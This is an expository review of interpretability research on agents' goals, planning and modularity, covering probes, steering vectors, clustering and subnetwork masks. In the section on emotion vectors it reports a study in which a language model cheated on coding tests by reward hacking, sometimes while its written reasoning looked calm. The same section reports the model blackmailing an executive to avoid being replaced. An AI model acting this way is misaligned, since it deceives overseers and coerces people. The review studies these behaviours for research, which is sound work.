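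Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might plan square by square. For each square of the eight-by-eight board, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe had five possible answers, the four directions and "never", and took as input only the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer. It therefore had 160 parameters, far too few to solve the puzzle by itself. These probes did much better than probes given the board directly, so the layers hold information about future moves that is hard to get from the board.

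The predictions, drawn as arrows, form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes drops a route that turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate, as we would expect if the agent were using the time to plan.

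To test whether the agent follows these plans, they built levels with a short route and a longer one. The longer route made the agent walk further in 200 levels and push a box further in another 200. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the longer route.

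| Layer edited | Agent walks the longer route | Same edit with random directions | Box takes the longer route | Same edit with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely between sets of random directions, so their averages are rough. The gap is still large, especially in the third layer, which shows that the agent uses the information the probes decode.

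The arrows predict behaviour better than anything the four-module animal offers, because they show where the Sokoban agent plans to go many moves ahead, while the animal's values forecast reward without showing the route. But knowing an agent's plan is not enough to know its motive. The Sokoban agent has only one task, so we already know why it pushes a box to a target. If it also needed food and water, the arrows might show it walking to the water without showing why it had put water first.

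The networks' design also made both the maze and the Sokoban studies easier. No part had an assigned goal, but each network kept its activations in a grid that matched the board, so researchers knew where to look for information about a particular square. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

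### A reward that nobody wrote

Sometimes mathematics can reveal what attracts an agent without a search through its neurons. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied an agent that receives no rewards, only a description of the state it should reach. It learns to represent each state $s$ as a list of numbers, $\psi(s)$, and does the same for the goal $g$. They proved that, under an assumption about what training achieves, the agent acts as if it were maximising

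$$Q^{\psi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \psi(s_t) \cdot \psi(g) \,\middle|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

This is an ordinary Q-value in which the reward at each step is the similarity between the current state's representation and the goal's. If the goal is represented as (1, 0), a state represented as (0.8, 0.6) gives a reward of 0.8, and one represented as (0, 1) gives 0. Anyone with access to the representations can therefore colour a map of the maze by reward to show what attracts the agent.

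The map changes during learning. Places that the agent has explored without finding the goal become less similar to the goal, and so less attractive. Once the agent succeeds, the states along the successful path become more similar to the goal. The theory also predicts that the agent will be drawn to places that are highly similar to the goal even if they are far from it, and experiments confirmed this.

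This comes close to a labelled drive in an agent without drive modules, and the label follows from how the agent learns. But the proof depends on one training method and covers a single goal. It also does not explain why the network gives two states similar representations.

### Labels from a model's own vocabulary

Networks trained on human text offer another source of labels. Some robots now run on models that learn from text and images before they learn to output movements. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) labels each neuron in such a model with the words that the neuron makes the model more likely to produce. The researchers selected neurons associated with words such as "fast" and "slow" and fixed their activations at a high value while a simulated robot carried out ten tasks. The "fast" neurons made the robot's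 hand travel about 28% further on average than the "slow" ones, although nobody had trained the model on what its movements meant.

A word attached to a neuron can correctly predict the effect of changing that neuron. But "fast" describes how a robot moves, and a robot can move fast for any purpose, so the word doesn't identify the robot's goal.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

Emotions are closer to drives, because they affect what a person prefers and how far they will go to get it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They found what they call functional emotions, meaning that the model behaves in some ways like a person under an emotion and that an internal representation of the emotion contributes to that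 behavior. They stress that this doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

The researchers started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character with that emotion. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion, leaving out the first 49 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each story. They subtracted the mean for all the emotions from each average and removed the main directions in which activations varied in emotionally neutral text. This left one direction, or emotion vector, for each word.

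The vectors' activity depends on meaning as well as wording. When a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, the "terrified" vector is more active in the model's later layers for a dose of 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, although the two messages differ by a single digit.

To see whether the vectors affect preferences, the researchers wrote 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every pair in both orders, making 4,032 choices in all. They turned the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players by their results against each other. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (r = −0.74).

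Next, they steered the model with 35 of the vectors, one at a time, while it read half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would now win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely followed the earlier correlation with preference (r = 0.85), which suggests that the vectors usually influenced preferences as well as correlating with them.

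These were answers to questions about what the model would prefer. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the same research, also covers reward hacking, in which a model passes a test by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. The model received programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating and subsided when its cheat passed the tests. Steering with the "desperate" vector increased cheating, and steering with the "calm" vector reduced it.

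When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of "calm", it cheated and wrote outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Someone reading only the text in those cases would have missed why the model cheated. This is strong evidence that a motive can be easier to find in an end-to-end network's activations than in its written reasoning.

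Predicting what the model will do from a list of active vectors is much harder than adding up four Q-values. In another test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that a company plans to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Moderate steering with "anger" raised that rate, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Weakening "nervous" also led to more blackmail. Several vectors can therefore influence one decision, and doubling a vector's strength can change the kind of action the model takes.

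### A momentary reading and a stored level

An emotion vector also tracks something different from what a drive tracks. The water module takes the simulated animal's water level as an input. This level persists from step to step, and an observer can look it up at any time.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no such lasting level for Claude's emotions. The vectors represent the emotion most relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. They may reflect a frightened user's fear while Claude reads the message, then the concern Claude is about to express as it starts to reply. In a set of messages chosen to separate the two, activations at the end of the user's message were only weakly correlated with those just before the reply (r = 0.11). If Claude writes a story, the vectors can represent a character's emotions and then Claude's own again at the end.

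The model can still behave consistently over a long conversation, because it can attend to the emotions represented at earlier tokens. But to measure how desperate the model is, a researcher has to decide which tokens to read and whose desperation each one reflects. Changing the vector at one token also leaves the vectors at earlier tokens in place, so it isn't equivalent to resetting the animal's water level to 5.

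*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg, 2026) argues that the comparison with emotions goes too far. In animals, an emotion reorganises attention, the speed of decisions and motivation all at once. Claude's vectors change its output without this wider effect. They are also more uniform than human emotions, which vary in the brain from one occasion to the next. The name "desperate" accurately describes the stories that produced the vector, and it correctly predicted more cheating. But it would be risky to infer from the name that the model will also narrow its attention or rush its decisions, as a desperate person might.

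### Where a language-model agent is trying to go

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it moved through grids towards a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time.

The model tended to go for keys even when the task gave it no reason to. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys lead to progress in games. Researchers found this tendency, like the maze agent's tendency to head for the top-right corner, by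 watching the agent in a suitable test. A designer listing the agent's drives in advance would probably not have included either.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations before it began to reason about its move. A small neural network correctly identified the contents of about 70% of the squares, and up to 75.7% in 11-by-11 grids. A linear probe identified only 39.1% in grids of that size. The reconstructed maps placed the agent and the goal in roughly the right area but located walls poorly.

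An imprecise internal map might explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the grid reconstructed from the probe, though even random errors in the map would make some wrong moves look right. Over all moves, averaged over grid sizes, about 87% were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the reconstructed one. One would expect the reverse if the model acted on the reconstructed map. The reconstruction did better than the real grid when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but that test is easier because more moves count as correct.

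A probe could also partly decode the model's plans. It predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards. Longer sequences were easier to predict before reasoning, when the probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guesses. Reasoning seems to make the next move easier to decode but the rest of the route harder.

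The interventions were much less successful than in the Sokoban agent. Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from grids where they had moved the agent or the goal. Changing one layer at the tokens the probes had read did not affect the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the move. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about where the model stores its goal. The probes predict their labels fairly accurately, but there is little evidence so far that the information they read affects the model's moves. The researchers call these tests preliminary and leave the causal question open.

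### Divided and undivided agents on the same task

These successes involve different networks and tasks from those used with drive modules, so they cannot show which design is easier to interpret. To find out, researchers would have to examine both kinds of agent on the same task.

Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki come closest in *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (2024). Their agents performed a task designed for macaques. A target appears on the ground for 0.3 seconds, and the agent must then steer to where it was, using noisy information about its own speed. In the modular agent, a network with memory estimates the agent's position, and a second network without memory chooses a movement. They call the position estimate the agent's belief. In the holistic agent, a single network does both jobs. The two agents have similar numbers of parameters.

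During training, each agent also has a critic, which estimates the value of the agent's actions. The modular critic has one part for belief and another for value. To keep them separate, Zhang and colleagues give the proposed action only to the value part, because the belief part cannot work out an action's value without knowing the action. When they gave the action to both parts, the critic lost its advantage, though it still had the same two parts. As with van Seijen and colleagues' fruit collectors, restricting a part's inputs had more effect than the division into parts alone.

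After training, the agents no longer use their critics, so the part that most clearly specialises in value does not cause any of the finished agent's movements. In the network that chooses the movements, the design confines the belief to the first part but cannot guarantee that the action is chosen only in the second.

The researchers trained linear decoders to read each agent's position from the neurons in its memory network. The decoders' errors were small for both agents under the training conditions. When the controls became 1.5 or 2 times as sensitive, the errors grew more for the holistic agent, and its performance also dropped more.

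The error is the distance between the decoded position and the true one, so it doesn't show that the modular agent is more readable. If an agent has lost track of where it is, even a perfect reading of its mistaken belief will count as a large error. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the error as a measure of how accurate the belief is. To measure readability, they would have to compare the decoded position with what the agent does, for instance by testing whether that position predicts where a lost agent will stop.

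The modules in this study also differ from drive modules because they divide the work into belief, value and action, and the agent has only one goal. *Interpretable by Design* (Zakershahrak, 2025) proposes another division for explainable reinforcement learning, into query-specific modules. Staples and Dulberg et al. compared modular agents with single networks, but they measured performance rather than how easy the agents were to interpret.

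It is hard to find a study that gives a modular agent and an end-to-end policy the same task and fairly compares how easy they are to interpret. Dulberg and colleagues' animals would suit such a study, provided that both versions learned from the same total reward. Researchers could try to halve the weight each animal gives to water without affecting its control of food, salt and warmth. In the modular animal, they would halve the water module's values. In the single network, they would have to search for a direction that has the same effect, with a fixed limit on time and data. They could then compare how well each change affected water alone, including in places where the animals had never been. The modular animal would start with an advantage because its water values need no search, but it could still do worse if its food module had also learned to steer towards water.

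## Whether ordinary training produces modules

Researchers who wanted to halve the weight that the single-network animal gives to water would first have to find where its network handles water. The search would be short if training had already confined that work to one part of the network. Separate parts would then do separate work, as the first premise requires, even though no one had designed them to. Researchers have looked for such parts in networks trained in the ordinary way, by studying the connections and by removing weights. None of these networks has drives, and most of them classify images or solve small puzzles, so the results are evidence about the premise in general rather than about drives.

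### Measuring clusters in the wiring

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each neuron is a point, and each line has a weight equal to the size of the connection, ignoring its sign. An algorithm splits the neurons into $k$ groups, and the normalised cut measures how much connection weight runs between the groups:

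$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total weight of the connections that leave group $X_i$. The volume, $\text{vol}(X_i)$, is the sum of the connection weights of every neuron in the group, so a connection inside the group counts twice, once for each end. Dividing the normalised cut by $k$ gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leaves the group.

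A simple example is a network with two inputs (nearby food and nearby water), two hidden neurons and two outputs (the value of approaching food and of approaching water). Each input connects to both hidden neurons, and each hidden neuron connects to both outputs. The two connections that run from the food input through the first hidden neuron to the food output have weight 4, as do the two that run from the water input through the second hidden neuron to the water output. The other four connections have weight 1.

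If we split this network by need, the four weak connections cross between the groups, so $W$ is 4. Each group contains two strong connections, which count twice and contribute 16, so its volume is 16 + 4 = 20. A fifth of each group's connection weight therefore leaves the group, and the normalised cut is 4/20 + 4/20 = 0.4.

A clustering algorithm will find some groups in any network with uneven weights, so the score needs a baseline. Filan and colleagues randomly shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled network and compare its score with the original's. In the small network, a shuffle might give the food input both strong connections to the hidden layer. The best split into two groups would then score about 0.72. But six of the 36 possible arrangements of these weights score 0.4, so a network this small could easily get its score by chance.

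### Reliable but weak clustering

Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then split each network's neurons into 12 groups. Some networks had dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, or pruning, which removed 90% of the weights in a final phase. The table gives the average normalised cut and, in brackets, the share of connection weight that leaves a group.

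| Training | Trained networks | Their shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.02 (84%) | 10.17 (85%) |
| Dropout | 9.97 (83%) | 10.30 (86%) |
| Pruning | 8.88 (74%) | 9.18 (77%) |
| Dropout and pruning | 8.35 (70%) | 9.25 (77%) |

All five networks of each kind were more clustered than every one of their 50 shuffles, so the effect is reliable, but it is small. If neurons were assigned at random to 12 equal groups, about 92% of the weight would be on connections leaving each group, and even in the most clustered networks the figure was 70%. Without dropout or pruning, training accounts for a difference of about one percentage point.

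The result also depends on the type of network and the number of groups. Small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across a whole image, were no more clustered than their shuffles after ordinary training on the digits, and were less clustered than their shuffles after pruning. Six larger networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, were each more clustered than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, though sometimes narrowly (4.13 against 4.19 for ResNet-50). When Filan and colleagues split 40 pruned networks into two groups instead of 12, none was more clustered than all its shuffles.

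An earlier version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used four groups and 320 shuffles. Among ten pruned networks trained without dropout on small photographs, one was more clustered than all its shuffles and five were less clustered than all of theirs. The paper calls its trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Both papers include a control that separates the effect of learning from the effect of having few connections. The researchers trained networks on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks could not learn. Pruning still lowered the normalised cut, from 10.29 to 9.34 in the later paper, but the shuffles scored 9.33, so sparsity alone explained the clustering.

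Networks without dropout memorised the labels when trained for longer on a smaller set of 3,000 random images. They scored 8.75, against 9.15 for their shuffled versions, a slightly larger gap than the pruned digit networks showed without dropout. So clusters appear when a network learns something, even if it only memorises noise. Random labels have no subtasks, so it is risky to assume that the clusters in other networks correspond to subtasks.

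### What a cluster says about function

The score does not determine what a group of neurons does, as the six-neuron network shows. Suppose both inputs have strong connections to the first hidden neuron, and both outputs have strong connections to the second. The best split now puts the two inputs with the first hidden neuron and the two outputs with the second. It again scores 0.4, so the wiring is just as clustered as before. If the hidden neurons are active and all weights are positive, one extra unit of food input in the original network adds 4 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 17 to the food output and 4 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 8 to the water output. In the rearranged network, an extra unit of either input adds 8 to both outputs, so the outputs no longer distinguish food from water.

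Clusters give researchers candidate modules to test. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* divided one clothing-recognition network into ten groups of neurons and switched off each group's neurons one layer at a time. In some cases, switching off a group's neurons in one layer lowered accuracy much more than switching off random sets of the same size from that layer. Many of the other sets were tiny or lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. This test can show that a set of neurons is important but not what it does, and the paper warns that it offers "almost no understanding of the specific function of 'modules'".

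The best hint that clusters are linked to function comes from a task that a network can divide into parts. Filan and colleagues placed two digits side by side and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum. With pruning, these networks scored 8.46, while shuffled versions scored 9.18. When the two digits were always the same and the network only had to name them, the scores were much closer, at 8.92 and 9.04. Processing each half separately is useful for the sum, so the larger gap makes sense, but the score doesn't measure whether the clusters matched the halves.

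### Keeping only the weights a subtask needs

One can also start from a function and look for the weights that perform it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, train a network, freeze its weights and then learn a mask, a list that marks each weight as kept or removed. In outline, the mask solves

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^N} \; L_{\text{subtask}}(w \odot m) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

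$w$ stands for the $N$ frozen weights and $m$ for the mask, which multiplies each weight by 1 or 0. $L_{\text{subtask}}$ measures the errors on one subtask, and $\lambda$ is a penalty for each weight kept, which removes every weight the subtask doesn't need. Researchers can then compare the masks for two subtasks, or invert a mask to remove only the weights it kept.

Csordás and colleagues tried this on two arithmetic tasks, in which networks calculated only the last two digits of each answer. In the first, a network added or multiplied two numbers, depending on a signal, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. In the second, it performed two additions, each with its own inputs and outputs. A network that reused its parts would have learned addition once and applied it to both pairs. These are the results for ordinary feedforward networks, which got practically every answer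 right before any weights were removed:

| Task | Removed weights needed for | Accuracy on that part | Accuracy on the other part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply | Addition | 13% | 69% |
| Add or multiply | Multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| Two additions | First sum | 20% | 94% |
| Two additions | Second sum | 21% | 92% |

Csordás and colleagues found that the networks had learned addition twice, once for each pair of numbers, in largely separate sets of weights. To check that the masks could detect shared weights, they edited a network so that its hidden layers received both pairs in the same form. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers. The weights for addition and multiplication were harder to separate, even though the operations differ. The researchers conclude that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves the network than on how similar the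 calculations are.

The simulated animal falls between these two tasks. Food and water have separate inputs but share the four outputs, and approaching either takes much the same calculation. The animal's single network might therefore learn a separate calculation for each resource and combine the results mainly near the outputs. This would help someone who wanted to change water-seeking alone, but they would have to work out the same calculation four times.

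Masks can also isolate parts of a network that are easy to name. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on nine of ten classes of photographs, which removed the weights that only the tenth class needed. Accuracy on the tenth class fell by 40–60%, while accuracy on the others hardly changed. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, one network misclassified aeroplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

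A mask finds one set of weights that is enough for a subtask, but the network may contain others. In the double-addition networks, the researchers removed the hidden-layer weights for one sum and kept all the connections at the input and output layers. The networks still got about 90% of the answers right for both sums. Similarly, an animal might keep drinking after the supposed water weights were removed from its hidden layers.

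### Subnetworks for parts of a rule

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) applies masks to networks trained on tasks that combine two conditions. In one task, a network is given four images, each with two shapes, and has to pick the odd one out. In three of the images, one shape is inside the other and touching it. The network could check "inside" and "touching" separately, or learn a single template for the combination.

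The researchers trained a mask to keep only the weights needed to check the "inside" condition. They tested the resulting subnetwork on puzzles where the odd image broke only that condition and on puzzles where it broke only the "touching" condition. If the network checks the conditions separately, the subnetwork should do better on the first kind of puzzle, and the network without the subnetwork should do better on the second. They repeated the test for combinations that included a condition on the number of shapes, and for a small language model that checked whether words in a sentence agreed in number.

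The subnetworks did significantly better on their own condition in all 16 combinations of model, task and condition, but removing them had a significantly selective effect in only 8. The removal test deserves more weight, because Lepori and colleagues found that masks could pick out a selective subnetwork even in a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so training a mask can itself create the function. Removing the subnetworks found in random networks did not cause the selective damage expected of a real module.

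Even 8 out of 16 may be too high an estimate for ordinary networks. For each subnetwork, the researchers chose the mask settings that produced the most selective damage on validation data, and they trained without dropout because dropout makes networks more robust to the removal of subnetworks. Some subnetworks were also large, with those in ResNet-50 ranging from less than 1% to about 42% of the weights available to the mask.

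These findings are compatible with those of Csordás and colleagues, because a network can keep two different conditions separate and still fail to reuse one calculation in two places. For drives, separation matters more than reuse. It would let someone change the water drive without changing the food drive, whereas a lack of reuse would mainly give them more calculations to interpret.

### Turning the axes

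Clusters group neurons and masks select weights, but a network may keep two signals separate without giving either its own neurons. Suppose one neuron's activation is the food signal plus the water signal, and another's is food minus water. If food is 3 and water is 1, the activations are 4 and 2. Switching off either neuron damages both signals. Yet half the sum of the activations always equals the food signal, and half the difference equals the water signal. If we set the water signal to zero and convert back, both activations become 3, which removes water and leaves food intact. On a graph with one axis per neuron, the two signals lie along the diagonals, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees aligns each axis with one signal.

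Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, search for such a change of axes. They multiply a layer's activations by a matrix and divide the result into three blocks, one for each of two functions and one for everything else. The matrix either reorders the neurons, rotates the axes, or applies a more general linear map that also stretches and slants them. Unlike a rotation, a general map can separate signals whose directions are not at right angles.

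To test a separation, they remove one block at a time while the network runs, and score the result with

$$\text{DDI} = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(I_1, I_2) - \max(U_1, U_2)\bigr)$$

DDI stands for double dissociation index. $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the intended accuracy losses, on the task each removal should damage, and $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the unintended losses, on the task it should spare. If the intended losses are 60 and 50 percentage points and the unintended losses are 10 and 5, the index is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

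They applied this to networks with 256 neurons and a memory, trained on 11 tasks from brain research. Some networks used an activation function called softplus, a smooth version of the rule that replaces negative results with zero, and others used tanh, which squeezes every activation between −1 and 1. Two of the tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a signal and reporting the stronger of two signals, had nothing in common.

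| Activation function | Choosing neurons | Rotation | General linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The two tasks separate fairly well in the tanh networks when viewed along the right axes, but someone who examined the networks neuron by neuron would have concluded that they had no modules.

A flexible enough map might create a separation that the network doesn't have, as masks did in random networks. Saha and colleagues checked this in networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a display. Rotation failed in these networks, but general linear maps reached an average index of 0.26. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. Single directions in the networks predicted the motion and colour signals well, but removing those directions changed accuracy by less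 than half a percentage point.

The paper also reports separate subspaces for content and artistic style in image networks, and for grammar and meaning in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. In one image network, reordering the neurons barely separated content from style, but after a general linear map, an image's nearest neighbours shared its style 16 times as often in the style block as in the content block. The tests measured only which images or sentences lay close together, although the abstract describes the results as ablations. They show that the information can be separated, but not whether the models use it separately.

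### The network or the description?

If the answer depends on the axes, modularity may belong to the researcher's description rather than to the network, and this is partly true of clusters in the wiring. In the original six-neuron network, we can multiply the weights into the first hidden neuron by ten and divide the weights out of it by ten. If the network has no biases and uses the usual rule that replaces negative results with zero, every output stays the same. But the best split now puts both inputs and that hidden neuron in one group and everything else in the other, with a score of 0.41. The clusters used to separate food from water, and now they separate early neurons from late ones. Filan and colleagues rescale the weights to remove this arbitrary choice of scale when they add clustering to the training objective, but clusters in other networks may partly reflect it.

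Separation by a linear map is less arbitrary. If a rotation can separate two functions, a rotation can still separate them after someone turns the axes, because two rotations in a row make another rotation. The same holds for general linear maps, apart from the limit on how much they may stretch. The accuracy a network loses when a researcher removes a block is a fact about the network's behaviour, whatever axes the researcher used to find the block. Whether the functions line up with single neurons is a different question, but it is also about the network itself, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately.

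The choice of permitted maps still matters, as it did for the translations that Sutter and colleagues studied. A claim of modularity becomes weaker as the map becomes more flexible, so anyone making the claim should specify the kind of map. A rotated module is also less convenient for a reader, who needs the matrix to find it but can point to a drive module directly in the agent's design.

The masks and the maps also require the researcher to name the functions to look for, so both methods could easily miss a motive that nobody had expected, like the maze agent's attraction to the top-right corner. Clustering the wiring needs no list of functions, but it doesn't identify what each group does.

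The simulated animal's drives are easy to list, but overlap between them may be the larger obstacle. When Saha and colleagues chose pairs of tasks that shared part of their calculation, the best index they found was 0.05, even with general linear maps. To reach either food or water, the animal must work out where it is and how to get somewhere else. Researchers might therefore find a separate direction for how much the animal needs water, but no separate part for how it gets there.

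## Whether training can force a network into specialised parts

Ordinary training scores a network only on its answers, so it doesn't favour keeping the calculations for water and food separate. Researchers can add a preference for separation to the loss (the number that training reduces) or impose separation as a constraint on the network. If this produced parts with clear jobs, a designer could get something like drive modules without deciding in advance where each drive belongs. The networks in these experiments have no drives, but the experiments help show what makes a part specialise.

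### A charge for long connections

In brains, a long connection between neurons uses energy and takes up space. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, built a similar cost into training. They give each artificial neuron a position in space and charge for every connection:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

Here $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ measures the network's errors, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between two neurons, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them and $\lambda$ scales the wiring penalty. A weight of 0.5 adds 0.05 to the penalty if its neurons are 0.1 apart and 1 if they are 2 apart. Every 200 steps, the method also swaps neurons within a layer, along with all their connections, if that shortens the wiring. A swap changes the network's layout but not its outputs, and it can help later training find a simpler network.

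In one test, a small network had to learn two formulas, $x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1 + x_3)^3$. It split into two parallel parts, each connected only to the inputs its formula needs. The error rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074. On two other sets of formulas, the error rose about eightfold and elevenfold, though it started very small. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%.

The parts are harder to label when the task has no obvious divisions. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. The network's diagram showed three separate branches, and removing one lowered accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. They compare the branches to voters in a majority vote, but each branch probably supplies evidence that the others lack, because if each could find the answer alone, the network would usually still work with one removed.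 The three modules are easy to see, but they all work on the same answer rather than on separate subtasks.

### Boundaries without assigned jobs

A designer can also build the modules in and let training determine what each one does. To see how well this works, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie trained about 20,000 models in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022). In the simplest version, a network receives two numbers and a code for the rule to apply. There are 2 to 32 rules, and each combines the numbers in different proportions. The modular networks have as many modules as rules. Each module gives an answer and a confidence, and the network averages the answers weighted by confidence.

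These networks could have given every rule its own module, but training did not find that arrangement. Some modules handled several rules while others did almost nothing. The researchers measured the neglect of the least-used module with

$$C_W = 1 - R\,\min_m p(m)$$

where $R$ is the number of modules and $p(m)$ is module $m$'s share of the work. If one of four modules does 5% of the work, the score is 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.8, while equal shares would score 0. Neglect and poor specialisation both got worse as the number of rules increased. Making the choice of module depend on the rule code alone helped only a little.

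When Mittal and colleagues assigned each rule to a module themselves, the networks usually performed best, especially with many rules. Networks that had to find their own division of labour beat single networks by only a small margin. The researchers did not tune the training of each model, so some of the failures might be avoidable. Béna and Goodman similarly found, in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, that separating the modules' wiring guaranteed separate functions only when the separation was extreme.

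The four-module animal avoids this problem because its designer gives each module its own reward, much as Mittal and colleagues gave each module its own rule.

### Penalising connections between groups

Filan and colleagues showed that adding a clustering term to the loss makes simple networks more clustered with little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, asked what the clusters do. They divide the neurons on both sides of a layer of weights into four equal groups, chosen arbitrarily, and measure how much of the squared weight stays within a group:

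$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\,\mathbb{1}[i \text{ and } j \text{ in the same group}]}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

Training then minimises the usual loss minus $\lambda C$. With two groups, an ordinary image network scored about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. A one-layer network trained with this loss could score 1 and still perfectly solve a task that involves adding numbers and taking the remainder.

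The penalty did not give the groups clearer roles. In a penalised network that classified small photographs, one group was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but groups in the ordinary network specialised just as much. When Gemma, a language model, was trained further on chemistry questions, its groups did not specialise by type of question with or without the penalty, and the penalised model performed worse.

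This is less surprising given that the penalty applies to single layers of weights, so the network can mix food and water before and after the divided layer. Even within that layer, a group that handles half of the food calculation and half of the water calculation scores as well as one that handles food alone, which is also a weakness of the normalised cut.

The penalty did have some benefits. In the photograph classifier, the smallest sets of weights that could recognise each class were on average 61% larger without it. The penalised connections made up only 0.4% of the network's parameters, so removing them cannot explain the difference directly. In GPT-2, another language model, ordinary training often left three or four groups that could each give the right answer alone, while penalised training usually left no more than one or two. With less duplication, researchers can learn more about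 what depends on a group by switching it off.

Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) were more optimistic about an earlier version of the method in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*. Golechha withdrew that paper in July 2025, and the later paper concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected".

### Making modules compete

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, leave the weights alone and put pressure on how the network uses its modules. They divide a layer of 512 neurons into modules, usually four. For each image, the module with the strongest activations stays on and the network sets the others to zero. The loss becomes

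$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(q(x_i)) - H(\bar q)\right)$$

Here $q(x_i)$ lists the modules' relative strengths for image $x_i$, $\bar q$ is the average of $q(x_i)$ over a batch of $B$ images, and $H$ is entropy, which is high when the strengths are even. The first term in the brackets favours having one module clearly stronger than the rest for each image. The second favours having different modules be strongest for different images, in even shares, which guards against the neglect that Mittal and colleagues found. Neither term uses the images' labels.

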